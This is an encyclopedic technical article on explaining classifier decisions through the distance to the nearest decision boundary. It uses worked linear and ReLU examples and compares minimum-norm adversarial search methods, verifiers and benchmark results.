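# Saliency from Distance to the Decision Boundary: Measuring How Close an Input Is to a Different Classification

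## What it means for an input to be close to another classification

Saliency from distance to the decision boundary is a method for explaining the decisions of a machine-learning classifier, a function that assigns every input, such as a photograph or a row of laboratory measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class. To explain a decision, an analyst finds the smallest change that moves the input into another region, then ranks the input's features, such as pixels or measured quantities, by how much they contribute to that change. The resulting saliency map gives each feature a number for its importance to the decision. Much of the vocabulary comes from security research on how small malicious changes fool classifiers.

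Most classifiers give each class a score (also called a logit in neural networks) and pick the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of one other class. In the question "why this class and not that one?", "that one" is the contrast class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. Between two classes, it consists of the inputs where their scores are equal and no third class scores higher.

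Comparing the sizes of changes requires a norm, a rule that assigns a single length to a change in many features. The usual choice is the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line length. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define an input's boundary distance as the greatest lower bound on the length of any change that alters its predicted class. The definition doesn't use the true class, so misclassified inputs also have a boundary distance, and estimating it requires no labelled data. The displacement is the change from the input to the nearest boundary point. The normal vector at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary there.

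An input that has been changed enough to cross the decision boundary can be called an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that shows what would have had to differ for another decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The mathematics behind the two can be identical. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a paper on finding such changes efficiently, defines an adversarial perturbation as the minimal change that alters the label. Its first illustration is a picture of a whale that a network classifies as a turtle after a very small alteration. A similarly small change to a loan application would hardly satisfy a bank customer as an explanation of why the loan was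 refused.

### The distance in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Let A be the predicted class and B the contrast class, and write w for the weights of A minus the weights of B. If the input changes by r, the margin m changes by the dot product w·r. Reaching the boundary means bringing the margin down to zero, so r must satisfy w·r = −m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖ times ‖r‖, which rules out every change shorter than m/‖w‖. A change of exactly that length does the job if it points straight against w. Hence:

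boundary distance = m / ‖w‖

displacement = −(m / ‖w‖²) w

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between A and B, and in a linear classifier it is the same at every point on that boundary.

Suppose a classifier uses two features, x₁ and x₂, to score two classes as A = 4x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 5x₂. At the input (6, 2), class A scores 26 and class B scores 16, so the classifier picks A with a margin of 10. The weight difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. The displacement to the nearest boundary point is −(10/25) × (3, −4) = (−1.2, +1.6), which leads to (4.8, 3.6), where both classes score 22.8. Moving any further in the same direction changes the classification to B.

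With more than two classes, the formula is applied to each contrast class, and the smallest result is the boundary distance, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set out. The nearest class need not be the runner-up, so ranking classes by score is a poor guide to which is closest. If a third class, C = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2, is added to the example, it scores 22 at (6, 2), well ahead of B, and its margin to A is only 4. But the weight difference between A and C is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the boundary with C is 4 away, twice as far as the boundary with B.

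The distance also depends on the choice of norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend their method to all ℓp norms by measuring w in the denominator with the matching (dual) norm. For the two-class example, the same reasoning gives the following.

| Norm | Length of a change | Boundary distance | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 2.5 | (0, +2.5) |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 2 | (−1.2, +1.6) |
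| ℓ∞ | largest single change | about 1.43 | (−1.43, +1.43) |

All three rows use the same classifier and input, but the explanation depends on the norm. Under ℓ1 it consists entirely of the second feature, while under ℓ∞ both features contribute equally.

Changing units has a similar effect. If we record x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values grow tenfold and its weights shrink tenfold. The weight difference becomes (0.3, −4), and the ℓ2 displacement falls almost entirely on x₂. A boundary distance therefore means little unless we know the norm and the scale of the features.

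### Sensitivity of a score and sensitivity of a decision

The most common saliency map, the gradient map, does not use the decision boundary. It gives the derivative of one class score with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score rises as that feature rises. For class A in the example, the gradient map is (4, 1) at every input. The natural reading is that both features are evidence for A and that the first matters four times as much as the second.

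That correctly describes the score of A, but it is badly misleading as an explanation of why the classifier chose A over B. Raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to the score of A and 5 to the score of B, so A's lead shrinks by 4. Raising x₁ by one unit widens the lead by 3. The gradient of the margin is therefore (3, −4). Per unit, x₂ affects the decision more than x₁ does, and it counts against A.

Following the gradient map out of class A also takes a larger change than necessary. Lowering both features in the proportion 4 to 1, as the map indicates, reaches the boundary at (1, 0.75) after a change of length 5.15. The shortest route raises x₂ and has length 2.

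The gradient of a single class score can change without affecting the classifier's decisions. Suppose we add 10x₂ to both scores, so that A becomes 4x₁ + 11x₂ and B becomes x₁ + 15x₂. The margin, the boundary and every predicted class stay the same. The class probabilities also stay the same if the classifier computes them with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. But the gradient map of A changes from (4, 1) to (4, 11), which reverses the ranking of the two features. The gradient of the margin is (3, −4) in both cases.

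Etmann and colleagues make the same point about networks, writing that the score values "do not necessarily carry any information about the classification decision", while the differences between scores do. They use the term "binarized saliency map" for the gradient of the margin to the nearest class. Roughly, they say, the ordinary gradient map shows what makes the input a member of its class, and the binarized map shows what sets it apart from the nearest other class. Both can be worth knowing, but an ordinary gradient map should not be captioned as if it showed what separates the input from another class.

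Both sorts of sensitivity also differ from credit, which is how much each feature's present value contributes to the margin. At (6, 2), the first feature contributes 3 × 6 = 18 and the second contributes −4 × 2 = −8, for a total of 10. The first feature contributes the larger term, but changing the second is more effective. A boundary explanation describes the effect of changing features, so assigning credit requires another method.

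### Where gradient maps came from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, gave an early general account of explanation by local gradients. They start from the Bayes classifier g*, the ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class. The explanation vector of an input x₀ is the derivative, at x₀, of the probability that the true class is something other than the class g* assigns:

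ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x) | X = x), evaluated at x = x₀

A positive entry means raising the feature makes the current class less probable. For a learned model with two classes, they use a simpler definition, the gradient at x₀ of the model's probability for the positive class. If a model gives only labels, they fit a second classifier to mimic it and differentiate that one.

Explanation vectors are gradients of a probability, so they also depend on the rival class. In the two-feature example, with softmax probabilities and A as the positive class, the explanation vector is p(1 − p) × (3, −4), where p is the probability of A. It is perpendicular to the boundary, but its length depends heavily on p. The vector is about (0.00014, −0.00018) at (6, 2) and (0.75, −1) at the boundary. With more than two classes, it may no longer be perpendicular to a single boundary, because the gradient of a softmax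 probability contrasts the class with a probability-weighted average of all the classes.

Their experiments show why an explanation of a single decision can differ from a list of features that matter overall. They trained a classifier on a data set of 150 iris flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, after standardising the features to remove the effect of units. According to the explanation vectors, *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A global ranking would have put petal size at the top without showing the direction of the difference.

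Baehrens and colleagues ran a harder test on 6,512 chemical compounds, which they described by counts of 142 molecular substructures and classified by whether they cause mutations in DNA. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over the test compounds, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to have a detoxifying effect had a mean rank of 138. For steroids, the gradient for one harmful substructure, the epoxide, dropped to just below zero, which is consistent with a 1983 report that steroids are immune to it. These results are good evidence that the model had learned real chemistry and that its gradients reflect it. They are weaker evidence that the gradient at a compound leads to the nearest compound of the other class, which the experiment did not examine.

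Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that their method can fail. Suppose three clusters lie in a row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero and so is the explanation vector. Second derivatives can still reveal the axis along which the class changes, but not which direction to follow along it. Where the probability is completely flat, second derivatives don't help either. Baehrens and colleagues suggested future work on global approaches "based on distances to the borders", which they expected to be computationally demanding.

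Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient to large image networks and called the result a class saliency map. For an image I₀ and a class c with score S_c, they compute the derivative of S_c with respect to every pixel value at I₀, discard the signs, and keep for each pixel the largest magnitude among its colour channels:

M(i, j) = max over colour channels k of |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j, k)|, evaluated at I₀

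Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. They justify the map by analogy with a linear score, where the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel, and by treating the network as approximately linear near I₀. They interpret the map as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

S_c here is the raw score, before the softmax. They first chose it for a related technique in the same paper, which generates an image typical of a class. A class's softmax probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to concentrate on the class in question. The raw score is a sensible choice for that purpose, but in a saliency map it leaves out the information that decides between one class and another. Taking absolute values also removes the signs, so even a map of the margin in the two-feature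 example would be (3, 4), which doesn't show that the second feature opposes A.

Simonyan and colleagues tested how well gradient maps locate objects. They drew a box around the object that each map highlighted and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where their top-5 error was 46.4%. The winning system's error was 29.9%, but it was trained on object boxes and theirs was not. So gradient maps tend to fall on the object, but when two classes are both kinds of dog, a map that falls on the dog doesn't necessarily show what distinguishes one class from the other.

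### What changes in a nonlinear network

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the margin is the same everywhere, so the boundary's normal vector can be computed at the input without searching for the boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, call it the only vector that faithfully explains a linear two-class decision. In a deep network, the gradient at the input can differ from the gradient at the boundary, so computing the normal vector generally requires finding the boundary first.

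The standard case is a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) describes how each input turns some units on and leaves the others off. Inputs that share the same on/off pattern form an activation region, a convex block with flat sides, inside which the network is exactly linear. The decision boundary is therefore made of flat pieces, and its direction can change wherever it enters a new region. Differentiating at an input gives the weights only for the region that contains it.

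One extra unit is enough to spoil the two-feature example. Suppose x₂ does less for B once it passes 3:

B = x₁ + 5x₂ − 4·max(0, x₂ − 3)

At (6, 2) the scores and their gradients are the same as before, so the linear formula still gives a distance of 2 and the point (4.8, 3.6). But at that point A's score is 22.8 and B's is 20.4, so the classification is still A. The real boundary follows the old line as far as (4, 3), then turns parallel to the x₂ axis. The boundary point nearest the input is this corner, which is 2.24 away, with a displacement of (−2, +1). The first feature now has to change twice as much as the second, which reverses the ranking given by the gradient at the input.

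Fromherz and colleagues encountered this in a program that certifies that no input within a given radius has a different class. The program projects the input onto the infinite extension of a boundary piece. If the projected point keeps the original class, the program returns "unknown" because it cannot determine whether the same region contains a real boundary point within the radius.

The region around the input may also contain no piece of the boundary. Then, as Wang and colleagues and *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) point out, the gradient is perpendicular only to the extension of a piece that lies in another region, and possibly to no part of the boundary itself. Both statements are about what this report calls the margin, a single function whose zero set is the boundary. The gradient of one class score need not be perpendicular to the boundary even in a linear model.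 For example, the vector (4, 1) is not perpendicular to the boundary between A and B.

How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Etmann and colleagues prove that the linear distance formula is exact for a ReLU network when the linear region around the input extends to the boundary, but real networks typically violate this condition. They also compared the formula with distances from an adversarial search, using 1,000 validation images each for a handwritten-digit network and an ImageNet network, and found a high correlation in both cases. This 2019 result is encouraging for the distance estimate but is weaker support for a saliency map, because the estimated displacement can have about the right length and still be spread over the wrong features. The networks were also trained with a penalty on large gradients, which Etmann and colleagues suspect made the ImageNet ones more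 linear.

Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the input, then the gradient at the input differs from the normal vector at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to the boundary. Gradients therefore approximate this normal vector best for inputs near the boundary and for networks whose gradients change slowly. For other cases, boundary maps start from the gradient at a nearby boundary point, which a search algorithm must first find.

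Networks with smooth units have curved boundaries. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that the boundary of a smooth two-class network is, with probability 1, a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Far from that surface, the network's output levels off and the gradient almost vanishes, as the softmax gradient did at (6, 2). As a result, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, worked much less well for probing the boundary from points that were not reasonably near the training data.

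High dimension adds another complication, because an input can be almost equally close to the boundary in many directions. In a linear two-class model there is a single best direction: a path at an angle θ to it must be longer by a factor of 1/cos θ, and a path at right angles never reaches the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) looked for further directions, all at right angles to one another, in which the boundary of a trained network is also close. Around each input, it found a large subspace where the boundary is only marginally farther away than at its closest point. The displacement to the closest point is then only slightly shorter than many alternatives, which can involve quite different features.

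## Measuring the distance to the nearest different classification

An explanation based on the nearest boundary point depends on how the analyst measures distance and how well the search works. Before searching, the analyst has to choose a norm, the units of the features, and whether to look for any other class or a specific one.

### Norm, units and permitted changes

In the two-feature example, where A = 4x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 5x₂, the norm affected both the distance from (6, 2) to the boundary and the features that had to change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so the shortest change alters only the feature with the largest weight, x₂. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the other features can change by the same amount without increasing the distance. Researchers also use ℓ0, which counts how many features change. The ℓ0 distance here is 1, and changing either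 feature alone is enough to reach the boundary, by raising x₂ by 2.5 or lowering x₁ by 3.33.

For images, minimizing the ℓ0 or ℓ1 distance tends to change only a few pixels, while minimizing ℓ2 or ℓ∞ spreads the change over much of the picture. ℓ1 is a sensible choice if the reader of an explanation wants a short list of things to alter. None of these norms measures how different two images look to a person, which perceptual distances are meant to do.

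The switch from centimetres to millimetres showed that the units can determine which feature dominates an ℓ2 displacement. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as Baehrens and colleagues did with their iris measurements, removes the dependence on units. But the distance then depends on the data set that supplied the standard deviations, and a small change in a feature that hardly varied in that data set can add a lot to the distance.

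In real images, pixel values must also stay within a fixed range, and a typical file allows only 256 levels per channel. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) leave both restrictions out of their analysis in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, and point out that the unrestricted distance can never exceed the restricted one. The restricted displacement can look very different, though. If x₂ could not rise above 2.4 in the example, the nearest permitted boundary point would be (3.2, 2.4), which is 2.83 away, and nearly all of the change would be in x₁.

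### Any other class or a named one

An untargeted search looks for a change to any other class, while a targeted search looks for a change to one chosen contrast class. If we replace the earlier third class with C = 4x₁ + 11x₂ − 32, then C scores 14 at (6, 2), behind A's 26 and B's 16. But the weight difference between A and C is (0, −10), so increasing x₂ by only 1.2 erases A's lead of 12, and C is the nearest class despite having the lowest score.

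The linear formula still puts the nearest tie between A and B at (4.8, 3.6). Both classes score 22.8 there, but C scores 26.8, so the classifier assigns the point to C and it isn't on the decision boundary. To reach B, we have to require B's score to be at least as high as every other class's. The nearest point that meets this requirement is (4.27, 3.2), where all three classes score 20.27.

| What the search looks for | Distance | Displacement |
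|---|---|---|
| any class other than A | 1.2 | (0, +1.2) |
| a tie between A and B, ignoring C | 2 | (−1.2, +1.6) |
| B with the joint highest score | 2.11 | (−1.73, +1.2) |

The last two distances are nearly equal, but their displacements rank the features in opposite orders. An analyst who asks "why A and not B?" and uses the pairwise formula would report x₂ as the more important feature, even though the shortest displacement that actually leads to B changes x₁ more than x₂.

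Untargeted distances don't have this problem, because Brau and colleagues show that the untargeted distance equals the smallest of the pairwise distances. If C scores higher than both A and B at their nearest tie, it must have overtaken A earlier on the straight line from the input to that point, so the tie between A and C is closer. This argument works only for the smallest pairwise distance. A targeted search should therefore compare B's score with the highest of all the other scores, and the analyst should check that the classifier assigns B just beyond the point that the search returns. The shortest route to B may also pass through a third class and so cross more than one boundary.

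### Estimating the distance from one linearisation

The cheapest estimate treats the network's scores as if they were linear. If i is the predicted class and S_j is the score of class j, then

linearised distance = min over j ≠ i of (S_i(x) − S_j(x)) / ‖∇S_i(x) − ∇S_j(x)‖

Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the linearised robustness. They compute one gradient per class, or 1,000 gradients per image on ImageNet.

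If the network isn't linear all the way to the boundary, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. In the earlier ReLU example, B = x₁ + 5x₂ − 4·max(0, x₂ − 3), the linearised distance is 2 and the true distance is 2.24. If we change the minus sign before the 4 to a plus, B increases faster once x₂ passes 3, and the true distance falls to 1.64. The linearised distance is still 2, because B is unchanged near the input.

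Theoretical work still relies on the linear approximation. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) define a network's local robustness as the distance from an input to the decision boundary of the network's linear approximation at that input. They prove that, within a restricted family of linear models, this distance is greatest when the gradients at each training input are aligned with that input. The proof covers only the linearised distance, and the network's real boundary may be closer or farther away.

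### Searches that reach the boundary

Security researchers call a search for a class-changing input an "attack". A successful attack finds an input that the classifier assigns to another class.

DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the linearised estimate until the class changes. In each round, it computes the linearised distance from the current point to every other class, then moves to the predicted boundary point for the nearest one. Brau and colleagues say this usually takes about three rounds.

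The ReLU example shows why DeepFool may not find the shortest change. The nearest boundary point to (6, 2) is the corner at (4, 3). DeepFool's first step leads to (4.8, 3.6), where A is still ahead by 2.4. The gradient of the margin there is (3, 0), so the second step lowers x₁ by 0.8 and reaches the boundary at (4, 3.6). The total displacement is (−2, +1.6), whose length of 2.56 is about 15% more than the shortest distance. The first step raised x₂ by 1.6 using a gradient that stopped being valid at x₂ = 3, and the second step leaves x₂ unchanged.

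Penalty methods look for the whole change r at once by minimising

‖r‖ + c · max(0, margin at x + r)

where the margin is the score of the original class minus the highest other score. Carlini and Wagner, who published the best-known attack of this kind in 2017, tried several versions of the second term and found this one the most effective. The constant c sets the cost of remaining in the original class. In the ReLU example, if c is below 0.2, the minimum is to change nothing. If c is above about 0.3, the minimum is the true nearest point, (4, 3), which DeepFool missed.

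With a real network, nobody knows these thresholds in advance, so the method repeats the minimisation for many values of c. Brau and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value and halved the search interval for c twelve times. The function being minimised also lacks the simple bowl shape it has in the example, so the minimisation can settle on a boundary point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it but not the closest overall.

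Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes a length ε and takes steps that increase the classifier's error, moving the point back to distance ε from the input whenever it goes further. If the class changes, the boundary distance is at most ε, so repeating the procedure with different lengths is a way to search for the shortest change. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) adjusts the length as it runs, reducing it when the current point has changed class and increasing it otherwise, so it doesn't need to try many values of c. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses linearised steps like DeepFool's but keeps pulling the point back towards the original input. This counteracts the kind of excess that DeepFool built up in the example.

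Brau and colleagues propose a much simpler line search, which computes the gradient of the margin once, at the input, and follows that direction in a straight line until the class changes. It then finds the crossing by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half in which the class changes. In the ReLU example, the line from (6, 2) doesn't meet the boundary until (4, 4.67), at a distance of 3.33. The method is fast and easy to analyse, but it can't correct a poor starting direction.

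### How close the searches get

Brau and colleagues compared these methods on four small networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. They kept only correctly classified images that were fairly close to the boundary and on which the searches converged. Their reference distance for each image was the shortest that DeepFool, DDN or the penalty method found. The table gives average ℓ2 distances. Distances in different columns are not very comparable, because the networks take images of different sizes and scales.

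| Search | Network evaluations per image | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search, every class | 16–17 per class | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 |
| DeepFool | 2–3 per class | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 |
| Penalty method | about 30,000–51,000 | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 |
| Shortest found | | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 |

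On the photographs, the average distance is 22% above the reference for DeepFool and 71% above it for the line search. Errors of this size matter more for a saliency map than for a robustness score. Even if the boundary were perfectly flat, a path 22% longer than the shortest one would differ from it in direction by about 35 degrees. The penalty method's 2% excess would correspond to about 11 degrees.

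A version of the line search that needs less computation follows only the gradient for the class with the second-highest score. On the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, this increased the average distance from 1.667 to 2.221, so the runner-up class is evidently often not the nearest in trained networks either.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a much larger comparison, found different results for DeepFool. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and some of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. Most of the networks had some defence against attacks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

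For every attack, they plotted the network's accuracy against the permitted size of change. The area under this curve is in effect the average distance that the attack found, with misclassified images counted as zero. They compared it with the area for an imaginary best attack, which takes the shortest change that any tested attack found for each image:

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack)

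Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the largest distance that the imaginary best attack needs. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best result, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

In the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN tied for first at 92.9% with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Two implementations of DeepFool were among the five worst, at 40.6% and 32.3%. In the comparison by Brau and colleagues, however, DeepFool came close to DDN on CIFAR-10. The defended networks may explain the difference, and so may Brau and colleagues' exclusion of images far from the boundary. The better DeepFool implementation took only 21 seconds in the benchmark, compared with 278 for DDN. DeepFool is reasonable for a first estimate of the distance but poor for finding the displacement itself.

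An attack can have a high optimality score even if its distances are inaccurate. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly, ε₀ is 1, and the best average distance is 0.2. An attack with an average distance of 0.25 would score (1 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.2), or 94%, although that average is 25% too long.

An algorithm's score also depends on its implementation and settings. On ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its original code, which used a different loss function. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, another library's APGD scored 26% instead of 90.9%, because its default of five restarts used up the budget. Analysts who report a boundary distance should therefore name the algorithm, its implementation and its settings.

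No attack reached 100% in any norm, so it makes sense to run several and keep the shortest change for each input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) develops this idea by choosing combinations of minimum-norm attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at three query budgets. On most models, the combinations matched or outperformed AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of attacks, at every budget.

### When the classifier returns only labels

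Bisection works even if the analyst can only submit inputs to a classifier and see the class it returns. Given any input from another class, the analyst can repeatedly halve the line between it and the original, and ten queries locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. But the nearest boundary point is unlikely to be on that line, so the search also has to explore other directions.

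*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares searches of this kind on ImageNet networks. It limits the size of the change, for instance to 5 in the ℓ2 norm, and reports how often each method succeeds and how many queries it needs. This comparison is useful for security but less useful for explanation, because a method can quickly find a change within the limit without coming close to the smallest one.

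Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, designed a search for cases where each query costs money, such as a bank that pays a third party for its loan model. The search first queries a small set of inputs and fits a Gaussian process to the answers. This is a statistical model that estimates the probability of each class everywhere and also how uncertain each estimate is. The search then looks for an input x that minimises

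d(x, x₀) + λ · |f(x) − 0.5|

where x₀ is the original input, d is the distance and f is the estimated probability of one of the two classes. The second term is zero on the estimated boundary. At each round, the search queries the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far, refits the model and increases λ, so that later candidates lie closer and closer to the boundary.

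ACE can also hold some features fixed, favour changing few features and reject inputs that look unlike the data. With these options, it finds the nearest acceptable input, which may be farther away than the boundary. Guerrero and Rojas tested ACE on data with between 21 and 784 features and report that it needs fewer queries than existing methods. Even the largest of these inputs are much smaller than a standard ImageNet input, which has about 150,000 values. ACE also assumes that a smooth function underlies the labels, so it could miss a narrow region of another class between its samples. Before quoting the distance, the analyst should use one more query to confirm that the final input has a different class.

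### Upper and lower bounds

The distance to the decision boundary is at most the distance to any input that the model classifies differently. A search that finds such an input therefore gives an upper bound, which a longer search can lower but not raise. Failing to find a shorter change doesn't prove that none exists, no matter how many attempts are made.

A lower bound on the distance requires a verifier, a program like that of Fromherz and colleagues, which tries to prove that the classification stays the same everywhere within a given radius of the input. If a verifier succeeds at radius 2.2 and a search finds a change of length 2.56 that alters the classification, the distance must be between the two. Running the verifier at radii in between narrows this range. An exact verifier will eventually narrow it to any desired precision, but the computation can take too long to be practical.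 For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size.

Exact solvers for ReLU networks can use mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's on/off state as a binary variable. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) cites work that used this method to check minimum distances rigorously. Each extra unit can double the number of combinations of states, although good solvers rule out most of them without testing each one.

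Incomplete verifiers save time by calculating a range for each unit's output instead of its exact behaviour. Any radius they certify is safe, but they may fail to certify some safe radii. In 2023, Brau and colleagues judged that many of these methods worked only for relatively small networks, and that the more scalable ones were better suited to ℓ∞ than to ℓ2. Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, but its guarantee applies to the resulting smoothed classifier and gives no information about the original classifier's boundary distance.

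A lower bound limits how much shorter the true displacement could be, but it doesn't identify which features that displacement would change. If the bounds are far apart, a saliency map based on the upper bound is provisional.

Brau and colleagues offer a middle way, a line search with a proven limit on its error. Let t be the distance that the line search finds and d the true distance. For any ρ between √2 and 2, they prove that there is a radius σ such that, for every input within σ of the boundary,

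t/ρ < d ≤ t

The proof relies on two facts about smooth boundaries. When the input is close enough to the boundary, the gradient at the input points within some small angle α of the normal vector at the nearest boundary point. The nearby piece of boundary also fits between two parallel planes whose separation depends on α. A straight line from the input along the gradient must therefore pass the farther plane, and so cross the boundary, within ρ = 2cos α times the true distance.

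The radius σ is larger when the margin has a large gradient near the boundary and small second derivatives. The radius is infinite for a linear classifier. Brau and colleagues recommend ρ ≈ 1.461, which maximizes their theoretical lower bound on the radius.

Nobody can compute σ for a real network, because that would require knowing the derivatives throughout a whole region. Brau and colleagues estimated it as the smallest distance at which a sampled test image broke the inequality. The estimates were 0.59 for the digits, 0.08 for the clothing, 0.13 for the photographs and 0.58 for the traffic signs. They then ran four attacks with the size of change limited to t/1.461. No attack succeeded on an image inside the estimated radius for the digits and traffic signs, but a few did for the clothing and photographs. With an estimated radius, the inequality is therefore a good rule of thumb but not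 a certificate. It also covers few inputs. Only 852 of the photographs were within 0.13 of the boundary, while the wider comparison included 5,424.

The lower bound fails in the ReLU example, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The boundary there has a sharp corner, and the line search gives t = 3.33. Dividing by 1.461 gives a lower bound of 2.28, which is larger than the true distance of 2.24.

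The rule still did much better than CLEVER, an older method that estimates a lower bound from gradients at random points near the input. With about 20 network evaluations per class, CLEVER's estimate was too high for between 32% and 67% of the images, depending on the data set, while the rule failed for at most 0.54%. These counts may understate the failures of both methods, since the reference distances were upper bounds. The test also gave CLEVER far less computation than the 512,000 gradients its recommended settings use, so the result is evidence only against using CLEVER with so little computation.

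### Why confidence and sensitivity are poor substitutes

Confidence takes much less computation than distance, but it doesn't measure how close an input is to a boundary. In the three-class example, the softmax function gives A a probability of 99.995% at (6, 2), although the boundary with C is only 1.2 away. Dividing all three scores by ten lowers A's probability to 60% without moving any boundary or changing any distance.

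In the linear formula, distance is the margin divided by the gradient's length, so the gradient's size can't substitute for distance. A large gradient indicates a nearby boundary only if the margin is not also large. How the gradient varies across inputs also depends on the network's training.

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) shows that two networks can make identical decisions even though only one is especially sensitive along the boundary. Its example uses two equally common classes that form round Gaussian clouds. The best possible boundary is the straight line halfway between the clouds' centres. Let r be an input's distance from that line, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let α be a constant that is larger when the clouds overlap less. A network that learns perfectly by minimising squared error, with targets of −1 and +1, produces the score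 tanh(αr/2), whose gradient is largest at the boundary. A network that learns perfectly by minimising cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, produces the score αr, whose gradient has length α everywhere.

The same example shows a weakness of the linearised distance. Dividing the score by the gradient gives the true distance, r, for the cross-entropy network, but gives sinh(αr)/α for the squared-error network, which is more than three times the true distance when αr is 3.

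Panahi and colleagues investigated the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaotic systems. For a classifier, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the layers can amplify a tiny change to the input, divided by the number of layers. Several earlier studies had found high values near decision boundaries, which suggested that mapping the exponent might reveal where a boundary lies.

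With three classes, the class probabilities can respond less strongly to the input on a decision boundary than on either side of it. Panahi and colleagues measured this response for three Gaussian clouds whose centres are equally far apart. On the boundary between two classes, those classes have the same probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. As the input crosses the boundary, the response reaches a local maximum there if a is greater than about 0.379 and a local minimum if a is smaller. They believe nobody had reported such a minimum before.

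Probabilities respond most strongly when two classes share almost all the probability. At a boundary point with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the response is 0.35 in suitable units. A short step towards the first class can change the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29. The response then rises to about 0.37, because the first and third classes now share more of the total than the first two did before. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on 21,000 points and found the predicted minimum at a = 0.35 and the predicted maximum at a = 0.40.

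The data are idealised, but one counterexample is enough to show that high sensitivity doesn't define a boundary. In both cases, the direction of greatest sensitivity at the boundary is still perpendicular to it. This direction can therefore be used as a normal vector once a search has found the boundary, even where the magnitude of the sensitivity doesn't help to locate the boundary.

Measurements from inside a network are even harder to interpret, because a hidden layer can expand differences that the final score ignores. Panahi and colleagues construct a network in which the hidden layer's expansion is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a point one unit away, although the part of the expansion that affects the score at that point is only 0.42. They also trained a small network on a standard artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. For 924 of 4,813 test points, the hidden layer's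 expansion was greater at the point itself than at the nearest boundary point. Additional training to suppress the irrelevant expansion reduced this number to 6 and left the accuracy almost unchanged.

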